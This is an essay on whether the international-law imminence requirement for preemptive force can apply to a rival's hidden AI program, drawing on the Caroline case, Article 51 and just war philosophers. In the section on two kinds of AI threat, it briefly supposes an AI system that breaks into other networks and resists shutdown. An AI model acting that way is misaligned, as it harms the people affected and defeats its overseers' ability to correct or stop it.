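# Can an AI Threat Be Shown to Be Imminent When Intentions Cannot Be Observed?

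## The imminence test and where it came from

In international law and the ethics of war, imminence is the requirement that an attack be about to happen. On a widely held view, a state may use force in self-defense once this requirement is met, without waiting to be attacked first. Applying the requirement means predicting that another party can attack, intends to, and will do so soon. For most of the rule's history, people based that prediction on physical signs a scout could see and on a hostile purpose the other side had made plain.

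Consider a state whose intelligence service reports that a rival is close to completing a very powerful AI system. The system might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, or it might lead to superintelligence, which far exceeds human abilities. The rival has moved no troops and made no threats or demands. Its leaders may want the system for medicine and industry, for their own protection, or to gain power that no one can resist, and they may not have agreed on which. Some of the first state's advisers argue that sabotage or an air strike could stop the program this year, but perhaps not next year. Is the state facing an imminent attack? Lawyers usually start explaining what "imminent" requires with the burning of a steamboat in 1837.

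### The Caroline

In December 1837, rebels against the British colonial government in Canada were camped near the Niagara River, and American sympathizers were bringing them arms and supplies on an American steamer, the Caroline. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia acting under British authority crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and untied it. The current carried the wreck over Niagara Falls. One American probably died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018), a review of Craig Forcese's history of the incident.

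The United States called the raid an unprovoked attack on a neutral country. Britain replied that it had acted in self-defense against a danger that the American authorities could not or would not deal with. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered in an 1841 letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. Kearley notes in *Raising the Caroline* that lawyers now commonly trace to this letter the self-defense rule in customary law, which binds states through long practice rather than by treaty. Webster restated his position in 1842 to Lord Ashburton, Fox's successor in the negotiations. Under Webster's test, a government pleading self-defense had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, its forces could do nothing unreasonable or excessive, since the necessity that justified the act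 also limited it.

Ashburton accepted the rule but did not accept that the raid had broken it. In Waxman's account, the two governments agreed on the law but left their disagreement about the facts unresolved. The formula therefore entered the law without a shared finding on whether the raid it was written for had met it.

The raid is also a poor fit for its later use as a precedent for striking first. Weeks before it, the insurgents, many of them Americans, had occupied a piece of Canadian territory in the river, and from there they had shelled the Canadian mainland and passing ships. More men and weapons were arriving. Forcese concludes that the raid is easiest to see as an effort to weaken an attack already under way, and he calls its use as a precedent for striking first "astonishing". Waxman agrees and admits to having made the mistake himself. The Caroline case is therefore the source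 of the imminence test's wording but not an example of how to apply it, because nobody in 1837 had to infer from preparations alone whether the insurgents would open fire.

The imminence requirement dates back at least to Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who wrote that the danger must be "immediate and imminent in point of time", in a passage that Erakat quotes at length in *New Imminence in the Time of Obama*. Grotius also considered an enemy who prepares in secret by forming a plot, laying an ambush or putting out poison. He held that an intended victim who discovers the plot may lawfully kill the plotter only if there is no other way to avoid the danger and the victim is altogether certain of that.

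### Articles 2(4) and 51

In 1945 the Charter of the United Nations changed the rules on when states may use force. Article 2(4) forbids member states the "threat or use of force" against another country's territory or political independence. Two exceptions matter here. The Security Council may authorize force to maintain or restore international peace, and under Article 51 states keep an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". States must immediately report their use of this right to the Council, and they may exercise it until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security. An armed attack is a grave use of force, but lawyers disagree about how grave it must be and whether a border incident with few casualties is enough.

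The larger dispute is over the words "if an armed attack occurs". Josef Kunz, writing in 1947, read them literally and concluded that an imminent attack was not enough. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, counts Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among those who also require an actual attack, although even Brownlie conceded that some offensive operations might justify a forcible response before they had resulted in one. Their case is also practical. Requiring an actual attack sets a clear line and leaves the Security Council to deal with threats that have not yet become attacks. If states may strike early, each also has a reason to strike before the other does.

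Writers who defend earlier action rely on the word "inherent". They read it to mean that the drafters preserved the right of self-defense as it stood before 1945, including Webster's formula, and they point out that the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited that formula. Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that Article 51 did not take away the traditional right to act against imminent danger. A practical argument is that no state would wait for a devastating first strike it could prevent, and few would obey a law that required them to wait.

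It is unclear which camp is larger. Deeks describes the strict view as apparently a minority one. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, found it difficult to identify a majority for either view at any given time, though he saw growing support for early force against imminent attacks and only those. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has twice declined to express a view because the cases before it did not raise the issue. If Kunz was right, a state that fears its rival's AI program has no right of self-defense yet, because a rival that is training an AI model has not attacked anyone. Whether the threat is imminent matters only on Bowett's view.

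Yoram Dinstein proposed a doctrine of interceptive self-defense, which would let a state respond once its adversary has "embarked upon an apparently irreversible course of action", whether or not a shot has landed. Lubell doubts that this apparent way around the quarrel is a separate option. A missile in flight that nobody can recall is an attack already occurring, so Article 51 covers the response even on a strict reading. Troops marching toward a border can still turn around, so a strike on them comes before the attack, even if it is called interceptive.

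### Preemption, prevention and the 1967 war

Anticipatory self-defense, in its broad sense, is the claimed legal right to use force in self-defense before an armed attack has occurred. Preemption is the narrower idea of using force against an attack that the defender believes is about to begin. Preventive force targets a danger that may arise later, when no attack is about to begin. Usage varies, however. Deeks reserves "anticipatory" for the response to an imminent attack and uses "pre-emptive" for the response to a likely attack somewhat further off.

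The Nuremberg judges applied the distinction between preemption and prevention to Germany's invasion of Norway. Germany argued that it had invaded to forestall an Allied landing. Relying on the Caroline formula, the tribunal rejected this defense because it found that no landing had been imminent and that the invasion had served, at most, to prevent a possible later Allied occupation.

The standard example of preemption is the opening of the 1967 war. Egypt had massed forces on Israel's border and closed the Straits of Tiran, the sea passage to Israel's southern port. Israel then struck first, attacking Egypt's air force. Deeks reports that a number of scholars treat this as the classic case of force against an imminent attack, and that Israel drew little criticism in the Security Council or the General Assembly. Thomas Franck has argued that most of the international community saw an Egyptian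 attack as imminent and found Israel's response acceptable, even where governments did not endorse it outright. Other writers interpret both the events and the positions of governments differently; Lubell contrasts Christine Gray's account with Franck's.

The muted reaction is weak evidence of a legal rule, since governments keep quiet for many reasons. It was also unclear whether Egypt's leaders had decided to invade. Their deployment showed that they could attack, and closing the straits showed hostility, but a government can also mass an army to deter or to bargain. Even the textbook case, with an army in plain view, depended on an inference about what the other side had decided to do.

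Imminence alone does not justify force. In 2004, a panel convened by the UN Secretary-General stated that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it, and the action is proportionate. Lawyers call the second condition necessity. The third, proportionality, limits the response to what is needed to stop the attack. Lubell distinguishes necessity from imminence with the example of an attack that is hours away but does not require force, because diplomacy can still avert it or the Security Council is already mobilizing. One can also argue, more controversially, that a state may need to act now against an attack that is not imminent.

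Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, makes that controversial argument central to *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He points out that Webster's formula is about necessity, and he treats imminence as one factor in judging it. A border skirmish can be imminent without calling for an immediate response, while the last chance to stop a much graver danger can pass before an attack is imminent. Oakley would instead ask whether an armed attack, or something tantamount to one, has been threatened or committed, whether alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable, and whether competent intelligence indicates that force is required now. The state in the opening example could more easily meet this test on timing, but it would still have to identify a threatened attack, and its rival has threatened nothing. Governments have also pressed for looser readings,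 mostly with terrorism and hidden weapons programs in mind.

### What goes into an imminence judgment

All self-defense involves some forecasting. Deeks observes that even after a completed attack, the victim may respond only if it expects the attacker to have the capacity and intent to strike again. By then, though, the attacker has demonstrated its willingness to attack. A state that acts beforehand has to establish four things, all by inference: capability, intention, timing, and the absence of other means.

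Capability is whether the other party could carry out the attack. Governments traditionally judged it by counting troops, ships, aircraft and missiles and noting where they were, since a division near the border is a greater threat than one in barracks far away. They judged intention by declared aims, ultimatums, previous attacks, and hostile measures short of war, such as Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967. They judged timing by signs of mobilization, such as reservists reporting for duty, supplies moving forward and units taking up positions for an assault. To judge whether any means other than force remained, they looked at whether talks had broken down and whether the Security Council was acting. Strictly, this last component belongs to necessity, but Webster combined it with the others, and in practice it is hard to separate from timing because a government with less time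 can try fewer alternatives.

The 2002 US National Security Strategy, which argued for adapting the old test, described the evidence the test had usually depended on as "a visible mobilisation of armies, navies, and air forces preparing to attack". Mobilization was useful evidence because it bore on several components of the test at once. An army assembling at a frontier has the means to attack, and its presence there suggests a purpose. It also gives a rough date, since few governments can keep their reservists in the field for long. Finally, it points to a particular attack by a particular enemy. Lubell finds in state practice and commentators' views that the threat must be specific and identifiable, an actual attack in preparation and not the "unformed potential" for one. Other governments could also see the army, so a state that struck first could point to it afterward as evidence.

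With terrorism, these kinds of evidence had already stopped appearing together. John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, noted in 2011 that al-Qaeda did not wear uniforms, carry its arms openly or mass troops at the borders of the countries it attacked. Officials mainly lacked the time and place of an attack. They seldom had to wonder about intention because, as Deeks notes, many terrorist groups exist exclusively to carry out violent attacks. A rival's AI program presents nearly the reverse problem. Outsiders may know where the work is happening and who is doing it but have very little idea what it is for.

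In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a distant peril could be imminent if its realization was no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. Applied to AI, this reasoning would allow a state to act years ahead. But the case did not involve the use of force, and Lubell points out that experts could assess the environmental danger by scientific standards, whereas self-defense requires guessing at another party's future political and military intentions. A state that does not know those intentions cannot show that an attack is certain, so it cannot rely on the court's reasoning to treat a distant threat as imminent.

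### Two kinds of AI threat

The threat in the opening example comes from a rival developer, a state or company building powerful AI for purposes it keeps hidden. Outsiders can observe part of its capability, such as its data centers, chip purchases and released systems. Its intention is much harder to observe, because training a model for drug discovery can look from outside like training one for cyberattack. Intelligence services may be able to estimate when the system will be finished, but that is not the timing of an attack, which may never come. A program still months from completion also usually leaves room for other means, such as negotiation or pressure, which counts against force even if the fears about the rival are correct.

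A different threat comes from an AI system whose own behavior is uncertain. Its developer may have peaceful aims and describe them truthfully, but the system could still do serious harm that nobody chose, for example by breaking into other computer networks and resisting attempts to shut it down. Looking for hostile intent among leaders would not reveal this threat. "Intention" may not be the right word for what drives such a system, and it is an open question whether harm that no government directed could be an armed attack.

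A rival developer's intentions are hard to judge mainly because it can hide them or lie about them. Someone in its leadership knows what the program is for, or will eventually decide, and a spy, defector or inspector might find out. When the worry is how an AI system will behave, there may be no such person, because even the people who built it may not be able to predict what it will do. One program can raise both worries, and resolving one doesn't resolve the other. A rival could open its archives, prove its good faith, and still be months away from switching on a system it cannot control.

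## What the imminence requirement is for, and what could replace it

Webster's formula sets out how urgent a danger must be before a government may strike first, but it doesn't explain why urgency should matter so much. The reason makes a difference for AI. If imminence is only a way of checking that force is necessary, good enough evidence of necessity could replace it. But if the requirement protects people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, even a very large danger might not justify a strike before the threat is imminent. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have mostly argued about this through cases in which one person threatens another, assuming that the reasoning carries over, at least roughly, to states.

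### Imminence as a proxy for necessity

In most American states, a person who pleads self-defense has to show both that force was necessary and that the attack was imminent. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, would drop the imminence requirement and keep necessity. He regards imminence as a proxy for necessity. The further off an attack is, the more chances the victim has to escape or get help, so force against a distant threat is usually unnecessary. He would allow force against a distant threat when it is necessary.

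Allhoff supports this by reinterpreting cases in which courts rejected self-defense. In 1978 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled against a prisoner who had stabbed a sleeping cellmate. The cellmate had threatened to collect on a gambling debt that night, and the court held that a threat alone did not make an assault imminent. Allhoff thinks the court could have reached the same result without mentioning imminence, because the prisoner could have reported the threat to the warden. He finds real cases of necessity without imminence hard to find, so he also uses invented ones. In one, an astronaut is repairing the outside of a space station when a colleague moves to cut his tether. His suit will keep him alive for two more days, so his death is not imminent, but Allhoff believes he may shoot her because shooting her now is the only way to prevent it.

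Allhoff reports an objection to this view from the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan. A man is having an affair with the wife of a hot-tempered friend who always carries a gun. He is sure that the friend will find out one day and kill him on the spot. Ferzan says the man may not kill the friend now, while the friend suspects nothing, because the friend has not intended, planned or done anything aggressive. Allhoff replies that killing is unnecessary because the man could move away or ask for police protection. He accepts that the man may kill the friend if there is no other way to survive.

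The unsuspecting friend resembles a rival AI developer that has no hostile plan today but might form one once it has the power to carry it out. On Allhoff's account, the missing intention would not rule out force. The obstacle would be showing that force is necessary, which his examples stipulate. In his main wartime case, a drone can destroy a terrorist training camp tonight, before the recruits scatter and wait years to attack. He admits that the recruits might lose their resolve or that diplomacy might succeed, but asks readers to suppose that neither will happen. A government considering an attack on a rival's data centers cannot make such assumptions, even if the threat is an AI system that might cause harm on its own. Necessity does not depend on anyone's hostile purpose, but the government would still have to show that the harm was coming and that only force could stop it.

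### Who may be attacked

Even if a strike were the only way to prevent a catastrophe, it would kill people, and the state that ordered it would have to justify killing those people in particular. Philosophers call a person liable to attack if the attack would not wrong them, usually because of something they have done.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, starts from the idea that an actual or imminent attack matters only as evidence that harm is very likely. He then describes a case in which doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes that gives him a greater than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. The boy has committed no crime, and even so high a probability does not make him liable. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to confine him for life to protect others, but says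 that this would be unjust to him and that society would owe him compensation.

Traditional just war theory treats people as legitimate targets only while they are actively posing a threat, which rules out preventive war. McMahan thinks this is too strict. In his view, people are legitimate targets if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, which they can be well before an attack is imminent. A husband who holds his wife captive and has threatened her life may already be a legitimate target because his present offense increases the danger of a later one. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 could have made it a legitimate target in a similar way, since the closure arguably already wronged Israel and pointed toward an attack.

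Planning can also make someone liable. McMahan imagines a patient who will be temporarily paralyzed within about a week. An enemy has written a detailed plan to kill him while he is paralyzed, the police dismiss the patient as delusional, and only one hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks the patient is permitted to kill the enemy first. In a variant, the enemy has formed the intention but made no plan. McMahan reaches the same verdict, though he acknowledges that it is unorthodox.

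In all of these cases the target has committed an offense or formed a hostile intention. Leaders who have not decided what to do with a powerful AI system may have done neither. The case for liability is even weaker for the people most likely to die in a strike. McMahan observes that preventive war mainly kills soldiers who do not know of any plan to attack, including conscripts and people who will have left the army before an attack takes place. Soldiers have at least joined an organization that exists to fight, whereas an engineer at an AI company may have joined to build a coding tool, and a technician may only maintain the cooling system. The objection is much weaker against sabotage that ruins equipment and injures nobody.

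A treaty could change who is liable to preventive attack. McMahan argues that if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire, and that this wrong could have helped make it liable. A treaty banning superintelligence would create a comparable offense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes once diplomacy has failed, even against developers who mistakenly believe the technology would be beneficial. A state that signed and then cheated would have done wrong whatever its aims. However, no such treaty is in force, and a state that refused to sign would not have broken it.

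Recklessness might also be enough for liability. Leaders who knowingly run a system that could escape their control impose a risk on everyone else, and McMahan's test refers to responsibility, not malice. But all the individual aggressors in his examples mean to do harm, so this would extend his view. The AI system itself resembles the boy, because people fear what it is disposed to do and it may not have done anything yet. If an AI system has no moral standing, shutting it down wrongs nobody, and liability is a question only about the people a strike would hit.

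### Institutions, mistakes and pretexts

The police and courts are supposed to protect people from violence, and self-defense covers the moments when they cannot act in time. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009), applies this reasoning to states, with the Security Council in place of the police. On this view, imminence separates the dangers that a central authority should handle from those the victim must face without its help, so it is more than a proxy for necessity.

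The central authority may be unable to act against an AI threat however much time it has. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto a Security Council resolution against its own program. McMahan's paralyzed patient is in a similar position, since the police had plenty of time and failed him for another reason. If a veto counts as a lack of protection, states could claim at any time that the Council had left them to protect themselves against a permanent member, and the imminence requirement would no longer restrain them. If only a shortage of time counts, a state that fears a program still months from completion must take its case to a body that cannot stop the program. This reasoning does not depend directly on knowing the rival's purpose. But Bakircioglu describes the danger as illegal aggression, and a company training a model may not be breaking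 any law. If the fear is that a company will lose control of its system, the company's own government is the obvious authority to approach first.

The imminence requirement also guards against mistakes and lies. McMahan cites Walzer's warning that accepting preventive war would encourage wars that governments mistakenly believe, or falsely claim, are necessary. He adds that citizens of most countries think the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. Allhoff concedes that this practical worry is the best argument for keeping the requirement, as a stopgap against overeager claims of necessity. The worry has a long history. *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (Clough and Stiltner, 2007) describes how just war thinkers, including Grotius, resisted treating fears about an enemy's intentions as grounds for striking first.

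Requiring a visible attack in preparation makes an honest government less likely to be wrong about a threat and a dishonest one less able to invent one. This purpose requires evidence that outsiders can check, but the evidence need not concern intention. Outsiders can check that a data center exists, but any case for striking it would depend on a claim about its purpose that they could not check. McMahan writes that an "intentionometer", an infallible detector of other people's intentions, would profoundly change the moral and legal status of preventive defense. Without one, he thinks evidence of intention is almost always too weak, and weaker for states than for individuals, because a state's conduct depends on many officials who disagree and face different pressures. He suggests that anyone who doubts this count how many predictions about states in last year's newspapers came true.

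### A sufficient threat without manifest intent

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, proposed a more permissive test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He drew the line at what he called a sufficient threat, which can exist before an attack is imminent. Such a threat requires "a manifest intent to injure", enough active preparation to turn that intent into a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk. Walzer required current signs, whereas the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel had been willing to consider a state's past rapacity and ambition.

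In the earlier example, a state is close to completing a very powerful AI system and has threatened nobody. The project could well meet the part of Walzer's test about waiting, if nobody could stop the system once it was running. Preparation is harder to judge, because Walzer does not count a general buildup of power. The preparation has to make an existing intention dangerous, and without a known intention, the work on the system shows only what the state may soon be able to do. The project clearly fails the requirement of manifest intent.

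Governments might strike anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity", but suggests that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes a prediction that a state falling behind in the race to superintelligence "will likely feel justified" in attacking the leader, because the leader's system could look like a threat to its existence. These are forecasts of how frightened governments would behave. Walzer's requirement that the intent be manifest depends on what a rival has shown, not on what others fear about it.

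Walzer's test could be changed to require only a sufficient risk instead of manifest intent, since waiting for a show of hostility may seem absurd when the possible loss is so large. But the remaining conditions would then fit almost any rising power. A country with a fast-growing economy and a modernizing army becomes more capable each year, and its neighbors could always say that waiting increases their risk.

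Relaxing the timing requirement alone does not help the frightened state. In *Just Strike*, a master's thesis by a US Air Force officer, Huntsman (2018) treats a threat as imminent when a commander faces the last window of opportunity to avert an attack, so the attack itself might be some way off. But Huntsman also requires a justified belief that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, which includes a judgment about its resolve. A last chance to act against a rival's AI program would meet the timing condition but would not show that the rival is poised to attack.

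### Certainty as a substitute, and the case for keeping imminence

Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, thinks the case for using force should depend on how likely an attack is rather than how soon it would come. He compares two hypothetical cases in which a state must strike immediately or lose its advantage. In one, its neighbor has a 5 percent chance of attacking in three days. In the other, the chance is 95 percent, but the attack would come in ten years. The usual view would permit force in the first case and forbid it in the second, which Vergara finds backward. He suggests that what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the bias toward the near has misled writers. Vergara would reserve the word "preemption" for force against a highly certain violation of rights. He would call force against less certain violations "prevention", which he thinks never justifies war.

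Under Vergara's test, a state facing a distant AI threat would no longer have to show that an attack was close, but it would have to show that one was nearly certain. It already faced that obstacle under the reasoning in the Danube dams case. Vergara acknowledges that such confidence about distant events might require access to the future, and he doesn't say how certain a state must be. His two cases involve the same kind of attack, so they don't show how the test handles harms of very different sizes. A 95 percent chance of a border raid would pass, while a 5 percent chance of human extinction would fail. Some readers will take that as a reason not to rely on certainty alone.

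Allhoff and Vergara both assume that self-defense is a single permission and ask only when it begins. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Steinhoff (2015) argues that there are two permissions with different limits. A defender has wide latitude only against someone who is attacking or about to attack. If shooting the attacker makes survival practically certain and using a taser gives a 99 percent chance, the defender may shoot, because an innocent person need not accept even a small extra risk for the sake of a culpable aggressor. Force against someone who is dangerous but not attacking falls under what German law calls a justifying defensive emergency. It can still be permissible, but the limits on harm are stricter, and its targets may fight back without doing wrong.

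Steinhoff also insists that the attack has to be imminent, though the harm need not be. If someone is about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill its victim ten years later, the attack is imminent. This explains Allhoff's astronaut case without abandoning imminence, since cutting the tether is the attack and it is seconds away. Allhoff grants that this reading is plausible, though he prefers his own. The training camp is different because the recruits have not begun any attack, and Steinhoff would apply the stricter emergency rules there.

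The AI counterpart of the ray gun would be a system that a government was about to release with orders to disable another country's power grid next winter. The attack would be imminent even though the blackout was months away. A program still in training is not an imminent attack, partly because Steinhoff requires the aggressor to have shown an intention to attack immediately. A state that bombed the program could at most plead an emergency, and the other side could rightly use its air defenses against the bombers. This defense of the imminence requirement is coherent, but it gives little reason to hope that the rules would keep two nuclear powers from fighting.

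### The expected-harm rule

A state that gives up both imminence and manifest intent needs another way to decide how much danger justifies force. The simplest is to compare expected harms, meaning the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. McMahan observes that a distant threat can carry more expected harm than an attack in progress, although he does not think expected harm alone settles who may be killed.

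Let p be the probability that a rival's AI program leads to a catastrophe if nobody interferes, and H the harm the catastrophe would do. Let e be the chance that a strike would avert the catastrophe if it was otherwise going to happen, and C the expected harm from the strike itself. The strike then prevents an expected harm of p × e × H. Under the rule, force is justified if this exceeds C, which is the same as

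p > C / (eH)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strike would kill 100,000 people and has an even chance of working, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Then eH is 4 billion, and p need only exceed 100,000 divided by 4 billion, or 1 in 40,000. A 5 percent risk that the strike starts a war that kills 1 billion people would add 50 million expected deaths to C and raise the threshold about five hundredfold, to roughly 1.25 percent.

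| Deaths in the catastrophe (H) | Chance the strike averts it (e) | Expected deaths from the strike (C) | Force is justified if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.0025% |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 50.1 million | about 1.25% |
| 8 billion | 0.1 | 50.1 million | about 6.3% |
| 800 million | 0.5 | 50.1 million | about 12.5% |
| 80 million | 0.5 | 50.1 million | no possible value |

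If the calculation leaves out the risk of war, the size of the catastrophe outweighs everything else, and a government could justify bombing a laboratory over a remote risk. The threshold rises quickly if the strike is less likely to work or the catastrophe is smaller than extinction. If bombing led the builders to continue in secret and with less care, the strike might make a catastrophe more likely, and no value of p would justify it.

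In the formula, evidence about a rival's intention matters only if it raises or lowers p, and the probability of an accident counts in the same way as the probability of an attack. Reassurance from the rival therefore works only if it brings p below the threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might avoid preventive war merely by making its adversaries more confident that it would not use superior AI to trample them. That is conceivable when the threshold is above 1 percent, but it is very hard to imagine a promise convincing enough to bring doubts about it below 1 in 40,000.

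The rule also counts every death equally, including the deaths of people who are not liable to attack. Huntsman draws on an approach by the philosopher Seth Lazar that includes people's rights in the expected value calculation. A crude way to do this is to count each innocent person killed by the strike or the resulting war as ten deaths. The 1.25 percent threshold then rises to about 12.5 percent, and the 1 in 40,000 threshold rises to 1 in 4,000, which is still very low. Anyone who thinks the right not to be killed is nearly absolute will want a much larger multiplier or will reject the calculation.

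Some writers object that states must accept some danger. *Risking aggression* treats the risk of being attacked as something states must accept for global peace, and argues that preventive war fails the test of proportionality. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2015) propose that states should generally not give security threats more weight than risks from other sources. To apply this principle, a government can ask whether it would kill 100,000 foreigners to remove a 1 in 40,000 chance that a natural pandemic wiped out humanity. If it would not, it should not kill them to remove an equal risk from a rival's AI. However, the principle tests only for consistency, so a government willing to kill in both cases would satisfy it.

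### When both rivals satisfy the rule

Suppose two states, A and B, have similar AI programs. A believes B's program has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and B believes the same about A's. With a threshold of 1.25 percent, each would be permitted to attack the other. Neither has to be lying or mistaken, since both programs might really be that dangerous.

The threshold also falls as each side takes the other's reasoning into account. It was 1.25 percent on the assumption that a strike by A would add five percentage points to the risk of war. Suppose A realizes that B is applying the same rule, and so estimates a 4 percent chance that B will start the war even if A doesn't strike. A's strike then adds only one percentage point. The expected deaths from striking drop from 50.1 million to 10.1 million, and the threshold drops to about 0.25 percent. B can do the same arithmetic, so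 each state's willingness to use the rule makes it easier for the other to justify striking first.

McMahan argues that anyone who defends preventive war must state the conditions that justify it, and be able to accept the consequences of every country applying them. He considers the reply that only unjust threats justify preventive war, so a state with good aims could strike an aggressor without granting the aggressor the same right. But both governments will believe their own aims are good. The reply is even weaker if the feared catastrophe is losing control of an AI system, because a runaway system could kill just as many people even if its builders meant well.

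A better answer is to have the rule also require necessity. If A thinks programs like these carry a 2 percent risk of killing everyone, it should think its own program does too, and it can remove that part of the danger by stopping that program, without killing anybody. It can also offer to stop if B does. Until A has tried this, it can hardly claim that bombing B is necessary. This argument works best when the danger threatens both states alike. If A fears that B will use AI to dominate it, giving up its own program could leave A weaker and more afraid.

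Defenders can also accept the result. Steinhoff already allows that two parties may permissibly use force against each other when the justification is an emergency, and a soldier or a philosopher might say that such tragic situations exist. But they then lose the ordinary meaning of a self-defense claim, which is that the other side has no right to resist.

Finally, they can count more harms in C. McMahan argues that each preventive war weakens respect for limits on starting wars, and the deaths in later wars that result belong in C. If A adds 200 million expected deaths for those wars, its threshold rises to about 6.25 percent, and its 2 percent estimate no longer justifies a strike. But nobody knows the right figure, and a government that wants to strike will choose a small one. A state that accepts this reasoning has reason to bind itself and others in advance to a fixed test, even one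 that will sometimes forbid a strike its own calculation favors. Allhoff's practical argument for keeping the imminence requirement rests on the same worry about what governments do with looser standards.

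## How states have stretched imminence against hidden weapons programs

The traditional imminence test, based on armies massing at a frontier, is awkward to apply to a bomb that scientists can build inside a mountain. Since the 1980s some governments have argued that waiting for visible preparations would mean waiting too long, and some lawyers have reworked the test in response. They first based it on whether a state had reached its last chance to act, rather than on how soon an attack would come, and later added other circumstances for governments to weigh. Both changes make it easier to justify force when the date of an attack is unknown, but they help much less when nobody knows whether the other side intends to attack at all.

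### From closeness in time to the last chance

The older reading treats an attack as imminent only when it is about to happen, while the newer one, the "last window of opportunity" standard that Huntsman uses, asks whether waiting would forfeit the last effective chance to stop it. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare, adopts the newer reading. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) quotes the manual's test, which is whether a government that holds back now would be unable to defend itself effectively once the attack starts.

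Suppose a government learns that a hostile state has ordered a submarine to sail tomorrow and fire on its cities in three weeks, and that the submarine will be impossible to find once it is at sea. The attack is not yet imminent on the older reading, but it is on the newer one, because the government's last chance to stop the submarine is before it leaves harbor. This example assumes that the government knows about the order to attack, without which it would know only that a submarine is leaving port.

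Lubell asks which event the last window of opportunity must precede. It could be the moment an enemy acquires a terrible weapon, the moment it begins preparing a particular attack, or the last moment at which anyone could physically destroy the weapon. These may be years apart. He also asks whether general animosity is enough to presume intent. The 2004 UN panel accepted force against imminent attacks, but its example of a threat that was not imminent was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons "with allegedly hostile intent".

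Some lawyers would relax the imminence requirement as the possible harm grows. Lubell doubts that such a sliding scale would work in practice, since dropping the time element for the worst weapons would abolish the requirement for them. He also suggests that the law might instead allow early force only against attacks that are both devastating and imminent, since writers who defend striking first usually have a devastating attack in mind.

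### The Bethlehem Principles

The next change came out of the fight against terrorism. Bethlehem (2012), in *Self-Defense Against an Imminent or Actual Armed Attack by Nonstate Actors*, proposed sixteen principles on using force against armed groups that are not states. Daniel Bethlehem had been the legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, and University of Virginia School of Law's *Readings* describes his aim as filling a gap between scholarship and the operational needs of states. His eighth principle deals with imminence. A government should look at all the relevant circumstances, and five in particular:

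- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is
- how probable an attack is
- whether the attack would continue a concerted pattern of armed activity
- how large the attack would probably be, and how much harm it would do if nobody acted
- whether the government is likely to get another chance to defend itself effectively with less harm to bystanders

Bethlehem added that a government may call an attack imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or what form it will take, provided the government has a "reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion. He explained this as a high degree of confidence based on credible information and all information reasonably available.

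Three governments have publicly adopted the list. The US State Department's legal adviser did so in a speech in April 2016, and the attorneys general of Britain and Australia followed in 2017. The Chatham House Principles of 2006, drawn up by a group of British international lawyers, had already mentioned parts of it, such as the gravity of an attack, the attacker's capability and the record of past attacks. But O'Meara regards the three governments as the first to set out such a broad position officially. He doubts that their view is customary law yet, because three states are too few.

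Neither Bethlehem nor the governments explained how much weight each factor on the list carries, or whether a strong showing on one can make up for a weak one on another. They proposed the list for attacks by terrorist groups, and O'Meara finds it uncertain whether it applies between states. A government that applied it to a rival state's weapons or AI program would be extending it beyond its original purpose.

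### Imminence as another word for necessity

O'Meara calls the broader reading contextual imminence, a term he takes from the legal scholar Christian Henderson. His main finding is that it works as a proxy for necessity. To decide whether an attack is imminent under Bethlehem's list, a government has to consider whether it can safely wait and whether anything short of force would work, and it considers the same things when deciding whether force is necessary. Imminence then adds no separate legal requirement. Unlike Lubell, O'Meara holds that an attack diplomacy can still prevent is not imminent.

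This resembles Allhoff's proposal to drop imminence and keep necessity, but O'Meara also requires the defending state to have positively identified a future armed attack. The state need not know the day or the target, but it cannot act against a danger, however grave, that might never turn into an attack. O'Meara thinks this requirement still separates the three governments' position from preventive force, which the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than half the world's states, has explicitly rejected.

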